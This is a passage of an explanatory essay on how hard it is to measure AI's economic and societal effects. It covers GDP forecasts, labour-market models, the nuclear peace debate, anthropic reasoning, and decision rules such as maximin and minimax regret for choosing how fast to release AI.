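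0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66%.

Acemoglu then lowers this to about 0.53%, because AI may save less on tasks that require judgment and have no clear right answer. Experiments had mostly tested tasks where anyone can check the result.

A more productive economy also attracts investment. If firms' equipment and buildings grow in step with output, GDP rises by the productivity gain divided by labour's share of national income, which is about 0.57. A 0.53% productivity gain would then raise GDP by roughly 0.9% after ten years (0.53 / 0.57 ≈ 0.93), or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

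### Why other forecasts are so much larger

People often compare this estimate with a forecast that AI will add $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy by 2045, which combines dollar figures and a date that the consulting firm McKinsey estimated separately. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimated that generative AI could be worth $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year, and that older kinds of AI and data analysis could be worth another $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion. The year 2045 is the midpoint of McKinsey's estimate of when machines could do half of today's work activities, which ranges from 2030 to 2060.

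At their full value, these sums come to about 16% to 24% of world output in 2023, which was roughly $106 trillion. They are estimates of what AI could be worth if organisations used it wherever it helps, however long that takes. Acemoglu's figure covers only the uses that would be profitable within a decade, in one country.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the inputs. The table applies Acemoglu's formula to different inputs, with the same two labour shares throughout. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a fuller model, but the table includes only its inputs, as reported by Fruits and Stout (2026) in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*.

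| Assumptions | Share of economy affected | Saving on labour costs | Rise in productivity | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, before allowing for harder tasks | 4.6% | 27% | 0.66% | 1.2% |
| The same, but firms use AI for every exposed task | 19.9% | 27% | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| Penn Wharton, early years | 10% | 25% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Penn Wharton, after two decades | 15% | 40% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
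| Half of all work, at half the labour cost | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | 23% |

The last row uses McKinsey's midpoint for 2045 and an invented saving of 50%. The result falls within the range of McKinsey's dollar figures, even though it comes from the same formula that produced 0.9%. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how much work they assume AI will do, how soon and how cheaply. Fruits and Stout conclude the same about the wider literature, which includes a Goldman Sachs estimate of a 7% rise in world GDP over ten years.

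McKinsey's growth figures are less dramatic than its dollar totals. It calculated that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 0.1% to 0.6% a year through 2040, depending on how fast firms adopt it and what workers do with the time they save. Over ten years that is a gain of 1% to 6%, the bottom of which nearly matches Acemoglu's estimate.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are out of date. The 27% saving is the average of two early experiments. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals took over writing tasks by about 40%, and in the other, an AI assistant raised the output of customer-support staff by about 14%. The 23% comes from a study of when it is cost-effective to use computer vision instead of a person to inspect things by eye. Neither figure describes the AI agents of 2026, which can work through long assignments alone. The 0.9% is best treated as an estimate for the tools of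 2023 under slow adoption.

The formula itself becomes less reliable as the effects grow, because Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. If AI made half of all tasks nearly free, spending might shift to the tasks that still needed people, and those tasks would limit further growth. Or people might buy far more of whatever had become cheap. The last row of the table leaves out both possibilities, so it is not a reliable forecast.

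### Running the future several times

Since the inputs are uncertain, economists can run a model with several sets of them. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, simulate slow, moderate and rapid AI progress in the American labour market. A worker's output on a task in their model depends on

(time spent) × (productivity of people at that task) × (fit between the worker's skills and the skills the task requires).

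AI can make people more productive at a task, take the task over, or lower the skill it requires. Althoff and Reichardt call this last change simplification. It matters most to less skilled workers, who can then compete for jobs that were closed to them. Workers choose occupations and learn as they work, and wages adjust until every occupation has as many workers as firms want to hire.

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%. The ratio of 90th-percentile to 10th-percentile wages falls by 24%, almost entirely through simplification. Verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs. People also learn less from easier tasks, which dampens growth.

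These estimates all assume that every worker uses AI. When Althoff and Reichardt included the cost of adopting it, which they estimated from current patterns of use and which is higher for less skilled workers, the rise in average wages shrank from 28% to 0.3%. The wage ratio still fell, by 15%. The size of the wage gain therefore depends heavily on the assumption about adoption, but the model predicts lower wage inequality either way.

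Wages rise and inequality falls in the slow and rapid scenarios too. But all three scenarios use the same equations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between climate models that separate groups built.

A model with a different structure can produce quite different results. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, leave out individual tasks and treat AI as a kind of equipment, alongside ordinary machines and buildings. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment. When the price of AI falls by 10% relative to those inputs, firms increase their relative use of it by only about 9%. A value below 1 means that AI mostly complements skilled workers.

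In this model, doubling the weight of AI in production lowers output by 1.9%, and halving the price of AI raises it by about 1%. Doing both at once leaves output roughly unchanged. Doubling the weight lowers output because firms come to depend on AI equipment, which they own very little of. Output would not fall if enough of that equipment were already in place.

Luduvice and Pinheiro's data show that AI equipment is quickly becoming cheaper and more plentiful. After adjusting for quality, the price of AI hardware fell by 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. The stock of AI equipment grew from $15 billion to $625 billion in the six years to 2024. The elasticity of 0.89 describes a period when AI was a tiny part of the economy and could rarely complete a job alone. If it has since risen above 1, AI now mostly replaces skilled workers, and conclusions that depend on the two working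 together would change.

### Effects that nobody put in the model

A model can only include the channels its builder thought of and considered worth including. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper covers AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the channels that could matter most, mainly research. If AI speeds up discovery, it raises the growth rate year after year, rather than only cutting the cost of existing work once.

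Suppose productivity would have grown by 1% a year and faster research raises this to 2%. After ten years the economy is about 10% more productive than it would have been, and after thirty years 34%. The objection shows that 0.9% is an estimate for only some of the channels through which AI could affect productivity, and that leaving out research amounts to assuming that its contribution within ten years is close to zero. It does not show that AI will raise growth by this much.

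The formula would also have failed on electricity, which helped factories mainly by letting owners rearrange them. A forecaster in 1890 who thought of electricity only as cheaper power would have multiplied energy's small share of costs by the expected saving and predicted a very small gain. A longer list of tasks would have helped only if it included moving materials across the floor and the forecaster had guessed that small motors would make much of that work unnecessary.

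The economist Daniel Björkegren made a related argument in *Nature* in 2026, writing that controlled studies capture only a fraction of AI's effects and that researchers also need imagination. An experiment can measure only outcomes that someone chose in advance to record. A trial of the first cars might have timed people's errands accurately and found that cars saved useful time, but nobody would have thought to record the growth of suburbs.

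Imagination can suggest possible effects but not their sizes, and a vivid story may seem likelier than it is. Imagination is most useful when it gives researchers something to look for. If someone imagines that AI companions will make teenagers less willing to put up with difficult friends, psychologists can start asking teenagers about their friendships now, while many still don't use AI companions.

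### When people stop behaving as they used to

Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, raised a deeper objection in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). Economic models of the time consisted largely of relationships observed in past data. Lucas argued that such relationships can break down when policy changes, because people change their behaviour in response. In the 1950s and 1960s, for instance, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended on what people expected. Once workers and firms came to expect higher prices, they built them into wages, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

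Models of AI's effects rely on patterns of human behavior that AI can change, whereas carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the same way whatever governments decide. Althoff and Reichardt estimated how people learn on the job from a survey that has followed Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. Most of them began their careers when employers hired beginners and let them learn on simple tasks. If firms stop hiring beginners because AI does the simple tasks, the survey may no longer show how people acquire skills. Schools may also change what they teach, and legislators may tax or restrict AI.

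Lucas thought economists should still build models, but from things that policy is less likely to change, such as what people want and what technology allows, and derive behaviour from them. Althoff and Reichardt do part of this, since the workers in their model change occupation when wages change. The model holds only some features of the past fixed, including how people learn.

Such models sometimes forecast well even when the thing they describe is new. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden and colleagues studied how commuters around San Francisco weighed time against money when choosing between cars and buses. From these choices they predicted that 6.3% of commuters would use BART, a rail system that had yet to open fully. The actual share was 6.2%, while the official forecast had been 15%. The method worked because commuters still wanted to save time and money when they could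 also choose a train.

Modellers of AI can test their assumptions one at a time in a similar way, if they state them. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how far AI can speed up, take over or simplify each task, and compared the ratings with experts' judgments, experimental results and changes in the skills that employers ask for in job advertisements. The ratings broadly agreed with all three. Acemoglu's 23% can be checked too. If surveys find well before the ten years are up that firms already use AI profitably for half of the exposed tasks, the forecast is too low, and researchers can learn this without waiting for the GDP figures.

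Checking each part of a model does not show that the parts fit together correctly. The models of Chinese imports started from well-documented differences between regions and still disagreed about whether the United States lost jobs overall. Climate scientists can test a whole model against a past eruption or ice age. Economists can try something similar with older technologies. For example, they could fit a task-based model only to what people knew about factories in 1890, then compare its forecast with what electric motors had done by 1929.

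## Which effects leave nothing to compare with?

Economists can test their models on older technologies, but they have no such check for some possible effects of AI, because the effects are unprecedented or would reach everyone at once. Examples are a war that AI causes or prevents, a general loss of trust, and a catastrophe that leaves nobody to study it.

These effects are hard to measure for different reasons. Some can be measured only with many years of records. Others would not show up in any test much smaller than the thing itself. For others, every possible answer would leave the same records, so records cannot settle the question even in principle. Even then, researchers can usually study the steps by which an effect would come about, test some of those steps separately, or count the occasions when the outcome almost happened.

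### Did nuclear weapons prevent a third world war?

The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years and never went to war with each other. Many people think nuclear weapons prevented a war by making it too terrible to start. Gavin (2019), in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, points out that they are explaining something that never happened, and calls such explanations "a methodological nightmare".

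Large wars may have become less likely since 1945, or the world may have been lucky. If they did become less likely, nuclear weapons may or may not be the reason.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, studied the first question using a list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, presented the analysis again and counted a war as large if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which puts it in the deadliest quarter.

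| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

To see whether chance could produce a drop that looks this dramatic, Clauset simulated histories in which nothing changed in 1945, keeping each war's actual starting year but drawing its size at random from all the recorded sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars.

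That test is generous because the calm stretch could fall anywhere in the history. A stricter test looks only at the years after 1939. If large wars arrive at random at their average rate for the whole period, we would expect about 8.5 in those 64 years, and there is about a 15% chance of five or fewer. Using the average rate before 1940, which includes both world wars, lowers that chance to about 5%. The result therefore depends on the baseline, as it did with productivity growth. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists other studies that found possible turning points around 1950 and 1965.

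Clauset also estimated that if large wars kept arriving once every 12.8 years, it would take another 100 to 140 years to distinguish the postwar pattern from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is well above the threshold for a large war.

The wait is so long because large wars are rare and wars vary enormously in size. Clauset compares them to a country in which people's average height is normal, but 180 million people are 17 cm tall and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met these people in random order would see long runs of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants no longer existed. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, quotes a Victorian who made a similar mistake, claiming soon after a peace of nearly forty years had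 ended that wars had been growing rarer for a very long time. Clauset told the science magazine *Nautilus* that a model with information on who fought whom, where and why might shorten the wait.

Waiting longer would not settle the second question, because nuclear weapons arrived at the same time as other reasons for peace. Mueller (1988), in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, lists several. Leaders remembered a war that had killed some 50 million people. The two strongest countries were fairly content with what they had won. Soviet ideology favoured revolution and subversion over direct conquest. Everyone believed that a small war between the powers could become a huge one, with or without nuclear weapons. Stalin also knew how much American factories could produce, because the United States had sent the Soviet Union 409,526 trucks during the war while also fighting Germany and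 Japan.

Gavin adds that nuclear weapons caused some of the most dangerous moments of the period. Without them there would have been no Cuban missile crisis, and perhaps no crises over Berlin between 1958 and 1961. Nuclear weapons could therefore have raised or lowered the overall risk of war.

Some researchers have looked for a comparison group by studying pairs of countries. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war fall steeply when both countries have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. Estimates of this kind have implied that nuclear-armed pairs are 2.7 million times less likely to fight. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* uses different statistical methods and finds no significant difference in the chance of war. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* reanalyses that work and finds that other countries are less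 likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed states.

Estimates can differ this much because there have been so few nuclear-armed pairs, and hardly any wars between them. The comparison also misses any effect shared by all pairs (the "missing intercept" problem). If fear of nuclear war made all governments more cautious, including those without the weapons, comparing pairs would not reveal it.

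The best remaining evidence on the risk of nuclear war comes from near misses, such as the Cuban crisis and the accidents that military archives have since revealed. These give historians several cases to study, even though the war itself never happened. If ten near misses each had a 5% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of getting through all ten would be about 60%. At 20% each, it would be about 11%. The archives can show how frightened leaders were and which safeguards failed, but historians still have to judge how close each case came to war.

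If AI makes a great-power war somewhat more or less likely, perhaps by speeding up military decisions, researchers will learn almost nothing about that effect from the number of wars for generations. They will learn much more from records of how officers used AI in crises.

### Trust in what people read and see

Someone who has never seen a fake video may trust videos less because other people have made fakes. Suppose undetectable fakes grow from 1% of online videos to 20%. A careful viewer should then lower her confidence in any video, even a genuine one, from 99% to 80%. An experiment that shows a fake to half its volunteers will miss this loss of trust, because both halves live in a world where fakes are common. The trials that paid people to leave Facebook had the same weakness.

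*Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) reviewed 86 articles and reports on generative AI's harms to the information environment, meaning the ways people produce, share and find information. Over a third raised the fear that AI would undermine democratic decisions. Only nine of the 86 claimed to measure any impact. They tested, for example, whether people could tell AI's work from a person's, how confident people were that they could, and whether seeing AI content affected their memory. All nine were one-off laboratory experiments on limited topics and media.

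Such experiments can test one step of the feared process. If people could reliably spot fakes, there would be less reason to expect a general loss of trust. But the experiments cannot show how much trust a society has lost. To measure effects on a whole society, two other publications in the review suggested tracking trust over time, tracking how much content is synthetic, or studying what happens after a sudden policy change.

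Each proposal supplies part of the answer. Repeated surveys can detect a fall in trust, but not its cause, since scandals and recessions lower trust too. It may be possible to estimate the amount of synthetic content even though the methods for recognising it are unreliable. Kobak and colleagues estimated how many abstracts scientists had written with AI's help without classifying any single one, and the same approach might work for news articles. A country that suddenly required labels on AI content would provide a natural experiment, though its citizens would still see unlabelled videos from abroad.

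Lai and colleagues recommend replacing a broad fear with narrower ones. A researcher worried about the erosion of knowledge might study fabricated scientific papers. The baselines would be how many unreliable papers journals rejected or retracted before AI, and how much the public trusted science then. Databases record retractions, but editors would have to supply the number of rejections. A researcher worried about democracy might survey people who meant to vote but didn't, and count how many went to the wrong place because of AI-generated information. Effects in hospitals and courts are even easier to study, because these institutions keep records and could note each use of AI.

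Adding up the narrow studies would not give AI's effect on democracy. Freedom House rates countries' political freedom on 25 factors, and AI might affect many of them at once. Every narrow study would also miss a general suspicion that anything might be fake. The effect of that suspicion is hard to measure mostly because the whole public shares it, which leaves no unaffected group to compare with. Comparing with the past is also difficult because nobody can now survey the trust that people felt in 2021.

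### When the only full test is to do it

Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by releasing sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight. Engineers can test the spraying equipment on a small scale, but it is much harder to find out what the spraying would do to the climate.

If aircraft keep adding sulphur to air that already contains droplets, the existing droplets grow larger and reflect less sunlight, so each tonne produces less cooling. Nobody can observe this without maintaining a large cloud of droplets.

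The other reason is that weather hides small effects. The Pinatubo eruption, which cooled the world, released about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Two eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released about 1.5 and 2 million tonnes, and nobody could detect a response. Models suggest that releasing 5 million tonnes a year would cool the planet measurably, but it might also weaken the monsoons that supply food and water to more than 2 billion people. Running a test that strong for a decade would be almost the same as adopting the policy.

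The experiment would also be difficult to stop. The warming that the cloud had masked would return much faster than it would have arrived without the experiment, and the companies and workers doing the spraying would have an interest in continuing.

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues are more optimistic. They used a climate model to study deployment at less than full strength and concluded that it could provide a meaningful test within a decade. A weaker test takes longer or gives a less certain answer. By the formula used above for productivity growth, halving the size of an effect quadruples the years needed to detect it. A weaker test also works better for global temperature than for rainfall in one region, which varies more from year to year. Even this proposal would change the whole planet's climate for years, though by less than full deployment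 would.

Solar geoengineering is hard to test because its full effects would appear only at large scale, but the indirect evidence is unusually good. Volcanoes provide natural trials at several strengths, and climate models that correctly forecast Pinatubo's cooling can estimate the effects that eruptions don't show. Large releases of AI pose a similar problem but have no equivalent natural trials. A company that offers a new system to 1% of its users cannot see what employers, schools and criminals will do once everyone has it. By the time the release is large enough to show that, firms may have reorganised around the system, and withdrawing it would also be disruptive.

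### Catastrophes that would leave no observers

Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Each has an even chance of a giant volcanic eruption during some period, and people survive such an eruption only one time in ten. On average, 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have had an eruption, or one in eleven. People who treated their own planet's history as a fair sample would put the chance of an eruption at about 9%, when it was 50%.

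The probabilities come from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. In symbols, if P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance that people survive one, then

share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is an observer selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some histories leave anyone to study them. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing histories the anthropic shadow. In their example, the risk is 5.5 times what the past record suggests, and the error grows as Q, the probability that observers survive the catastrophe, falls. If Q is zero, every planet with observers has a clean record, however dangerous its volcanoes.

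Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this leaves out half the evidence, since having survived is also a reason to think the risk is low. Suppose the people of one planet find two eruptions in 22 periods and want to know whether the chance per period is one in eleven, the rate in their record, or one in two. Let Q be one in ten, as before.

- Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven.
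- Among planets that survive, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is one in two. This is the anthropic shadow.

Dividing the first number by the second shows that the evidence favours one in eleven by more than 5,000 to 1. The recorded rate is the right guide, provided the record is long.

The disagreement is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence when they could not have observed anything else. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and would have existed whatever happened here. She can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence of low risk, and people on Earth know the same facts. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, concludes that the anthropic shadow fails under both of the main rules philosophers use for reasoning about one's own existence. It criticises the popular claim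 that surviving the Cold War is no evidence of anything.

Whether we can count our own survival as evidence sometimes makes little practical difference. Physicists once asked whether a particle accelerator could set off a collapse of empty space that would destroy the Earth. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years and the Earth is still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to notice if it were not. But an earlier calculation relied on when the Earth formed. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed rather late. This put the natural rate below one in a billion per year. Thomas shows that the plain argument from survival gives a similar, slightly tighter limit.

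### Why surviving so far is weak evidence about something new

All of that concerns hazards that have existed for a long time. For a new hazard, the trouble is the shortness of the record. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p in every year and that n years have passed without one. The largest p that the record cannot exclude, at the usual 95% level, is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

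| Hazard | Years without the catastrophe | Largest yearly risk not excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from natural causes | 200,000 | 0.0015% |
| Nuclear war since 1945 | 81 | 3.6% |
| Any catastrophe from a four-year-old technology | 4 | 53% |

Four quiet years since ChatGPT's release would therefore be compatible with a serious risk or with none. Even this calculation overstates the evidence from those years, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. The AI systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not, so the earlier years are evidence about less capable systems.

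Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care, and notes that people cannot un-invent a technology.

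Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. But nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. He considers it an open question whether a black ball exists, and thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that none does.

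People have invented many technologies without destroying civilization, which is some evidence that technologies that would destroy it are rare. The evidence would be stronger if past and future inventions were alike, but inventions have become more powerful over time, from the plough to the engineered virus.

Near misses help here too. A discussion under the online essay *Anthropically Blind* gives an example with coins. In the two-coin case, you toss both and die if both land on 1. Each coin is either fair or harmless, and a harmless coin always shows 0. If you have survived many tosses and neither coin has ever shown a 1, you are probably safe. If each has shown a 1 at different times, you know that both are fair, and your chance of dying on the next toss is one in four, however many you have survived. The equivalent for AI would be to record every safeguard failure, even when another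 safeguard prevents harm.

### Early choices that last for centuries

Mathematicians use another kind of urn to study path dependence, in which early events steer what follows. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue one. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. After thousands of draws the share of red barely changes, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%, and the colour drawn first has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. An observer who arrives late and sees a stable share of, say, 80% red may suppose that something about red made this inevitable.

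In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 visitors to a website could download songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds", and in eight of them each visitor could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but the popularity of the others varied widely between worlds. One middling song ranked first in one world and fortieth in another.

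Nobody can rerun a country's history to see what a technology changed. Gavin describes how American government changed after 1950. The United States had never had permanent peacetime alliances, and had largely disbanded its forces after each war. Nuclear strategy required allies, troops stationed abroad and decisions within minutes, and the power to make war moved from Congress to the president. These arrangements outlived the Soviet Union. Perhaps the United States would have adopted them anyway, as the richest country in a damaged world. Historians can trace the reasons officials gave at the time, which is evidence of how the bomb may have led to these changes, but they can't observe how the country would have developed without it.

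Effects that last for centuries can sometimes be measured, if neighbouring places were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their prospects. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish rulers of Peru forced villages within a certain area to send men to work in the mines. The economist Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of the old border and estimated in 2010 that household consumption was about 25% lower inside the area. Nobody had the data and the method to make this estimate until about two centuries after the system ended.

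With AI, the early choices might concern whether children learn to write before they use chatbots, or whether officials must explain decisions that software made. It is too soon to compare the effects of these choices because countries have hardly diverged. Countries that choose differently now, for whatever reason, preserve evidence for later comparisons. If every country makes the same choice, comparison may become impossible even in principle, because future economists will have no border across which to compare outcomes.

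### Can people invent unmeasurable harms without limit?

A sceptic may object that this makes pessimism too easy to defend. If a harm is impossible to measure, no evidence can count against it, and anyone can make up another. Someone could claim that chatbots are slowly making friendship less meaningful, or that they are making a world war more likely. Whoever invents the harm also chooses its size, so they can make it outweigh any measured benefit.

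Defenders of costly policies can use the same argument. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?*, which is sceptical of American alarm about nuclear weapons, notes that someone could credit those policies with preventing a nuclear disaster, and that such a claim is hard to prove or disprove. Bostrom's urn raises the same worry, because the remedy he considers for the worst inventions is constant surveillance of everyone. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that some black balls exist but rejects that remedy.

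The sceptic is right that a harm isn't likely just because we can't measure it. The same is true of benefits, such as an optimist's claim that chatbots have prevented a war without anyone noticing. But some claims that we can't test as a whole have parts that we can test. In 1933, someone might have feared that anyone could soon build a nuclear bomb from glass and wire. Nobody had ever observed such a catastrophe, but physicists could test the crucial step in a laboratory by finding out how much material a chain reaction needs and how hard that material is to make. The results ruled out that fear, though people still had reason to fear that governments able to afford the material would build a bomb.

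Researchers can't check a claim that AI will drain the meaning from friendship against intermediate effects until its author names one, such as teenagers seeing their friends less often, and agrees to become less confident if it doesn't happen. If nothing teenagers did would change the author's mind, the author has given other people no reason to adopt the belief.

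## How should one choose when the uncertainty will not go away?

Governments, schools and firms must decide how quickly to adopt AI while researchers still disagree about its effects, and some of those disagreements may never be resolved. Waiting for an answer is also a choice, and it has drawbacks too. Decision theory offers several rules for such cases, and they can lead to different choices from the same facts.

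In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A fire insurer faces risk, because it can use long records to estimate roughly how many houses will burn down each year, though not which ones. Someone launching a new kind of business faces uncertainty, because there is no record of similar ventures from which to estimate the chance of success. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. Under deep uncertainty, informed people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on a model of how choices lead to outcomes. AI's effect on the chance of war is a case of deep uncertainty, while its effect on how long a programmer takes to finish a set task is much closer to risk.

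Many statisticians argue that a decision maker can always settle on a probability, if only as a personal degree of belief. That turns every problem into one of risk. But two officials with the same evidence may settle on probabilities of 2% and 30%, and neither may be able to give the other a reason to change their estimate.

### Three rules, three answers

Suppose a government can release a powerful new AI system to everyone at once (fast), release it in a few regions and sectors first (staged), or keep it out (halt). The world may be benign, where the system does a lot of good, or harmful, where wide use does great damage. The invented payoffs below combine everything the government cares about into one scale, where 0 is society as it is now.

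| Path | Benign world | Harmful world | Average at a 10% chance of harm | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | −200 | 70 | −200 | 200 |
| Staged | 70 | −20 | 61 | −20 | 30 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The usual rule is to maximise expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. The fast path has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−200) = 70, the highest of the three, so a government that follows this rule chooses the fast path.

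A government that follows maximin compares paths only by their worst possible outcomes, regardless of probability. Halting never does worse than 0, so the government halts.

Minimax regret compares each path with the one that would have been best in hindsight. In the benign world, fast is best, so staging has a regret of 30 and halting a regret of 100. In the harmful world, halting is best, so fast has a regret of 200 and staging a regret of 20. The largest regret is 30 for staging, 100 for halting and 200 for fast, so a government that follows minimax regret stages the release.

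The choice between fast and staged by expected value depends on two quantities. Staging gives up L = 30 in the benign world and avoids D = 180 of damage in the harmful one. Fast has the higher average only if the chance of harm is below

L / (L + D) = 30 / 210,

or one in seven. Halting beats staging only if the chance of harm is above seven in nine.

Small changes to the story can change the verdicts.

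| Change to the payoffs | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast | Halt | Staged |
| A fast release costs 2,000 in the harmful world | Staged | Halt | Staged |
| Halting costs 30 in the harmful world, because other countries press ahead | Fast | Staged | Staged |
| Staging costs 120 in the harmful world, because damage spreads from the first regions | Fast | Halt | Halt |

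Minimax regret can also change its recommendation when a new option is added, even if it would not recommend that option. Suppose there is a fourth path, a crash programme that yields 300 in the benign world and −5,000 in the harmful one. At a 10% chance of harm, none of the three rules would recommend it. But it raises the best payoff in the benign world to 300, so the regret there becomes 230 for the staged path and 200 for the fast one. A government that follows minimax regret would therefore switch from the staged path to the fast one.

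### Better safe than sorry

Maximin resembles the precautionary principle, which is best known from environmental law and has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, gives a weak version. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, gives a stronger one. It applies to any threat of harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

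Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Suppose part of the 100 in the benign world comes from new medicines that would save patients' lives. Halting then threatens human health too, and the strong principle forbids it along with the other two paths. This is hard to see because the table sets the present at 0, so deaths from diseases that AI might have cured appear only as a missed gain.

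Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. Air crashes alarm the public more than heatwaves do, for example. They also tend to overlook the new risks that a rule against an old risk may create.

Precaution can also do harm that is hard to see. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a legal change put more firms at risk of liability for faulty ones. Patients cannot identify the implants that were never invented. On the other hand, Sunstein refers to a collection of cases in which governments acted too slowly, including on asbestos and sulphur dioxide.

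The objection does not apply to the Rio version, which says only that uncertainty is not an excuse. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower use of maximin, based on conditions set out by John Rawls. He considers maximin reasonable when people have little basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious choice guarantees, and face other choices that could have unacceptable outcomes. In the invented table, the case for halting fails these conditions because a gain of 100 matters and a loss of 20 from staging is bearable. If the possible loss were 20,000, the case for halting would be much stronger. Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, and judging that brings back some of the argument about probabilities.

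### When the evidence gives only a range

Studies of AI often end in a range of possible effects, as the comparisons between occupations did. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), the economist Charles Manski argues that researchers too often reach a single number by making assumptions they can't defend, or by answering a different question from the one policymakers face. He would rather report the range that defensible assumptions support and choose by minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. He favors this rule because, when that shortfall is small, the chosen option is close to the best one wherever in the range the true effect lies.

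Suppose 60% of pupils pass an exam with ordinary teaching, and the evidence shows only that between 50% and 80% would pass with an AI tutor. If every school uses the tutor, the pass rate could end up 10 points lower than it need have been. If none does, it could end up 20 points lower. But a government can also give the tutor to some pupils and not others. Manski shows that the share that minimises the largest regret is

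share with the tutor = (most the tutor could gain) / (most it could gain + most it could lose),

which here is 20 / (20 + 10), or two thirds. If the tutor turns out to be excellent, the third of pupils without it lose 20 points, an average loss of 6.7. If it turns out to be poor, the two thirds with it lose 10 points, which is also an average of 6.7. Like an investor who spreads money over several companies, the government gives up the chance of being entirely right in order to avoid being badly wrong.

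People who accept splitting money between investments often object to splitting pupils or patients between treatments, because it treats similar people differently. Manski replies that a lottery gives everyone the same chance of each treatment, though he grants that they end up treated unequally. The lottery is also a randomised trial. If a new group of pupils arrives each year, the government can use last year's results to narrow the range of possible effects and adjust the share assigned to each treatment, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, notes that a split may not be best if running two systems has large fixed costs, or if people value equal treatment for its own sake.

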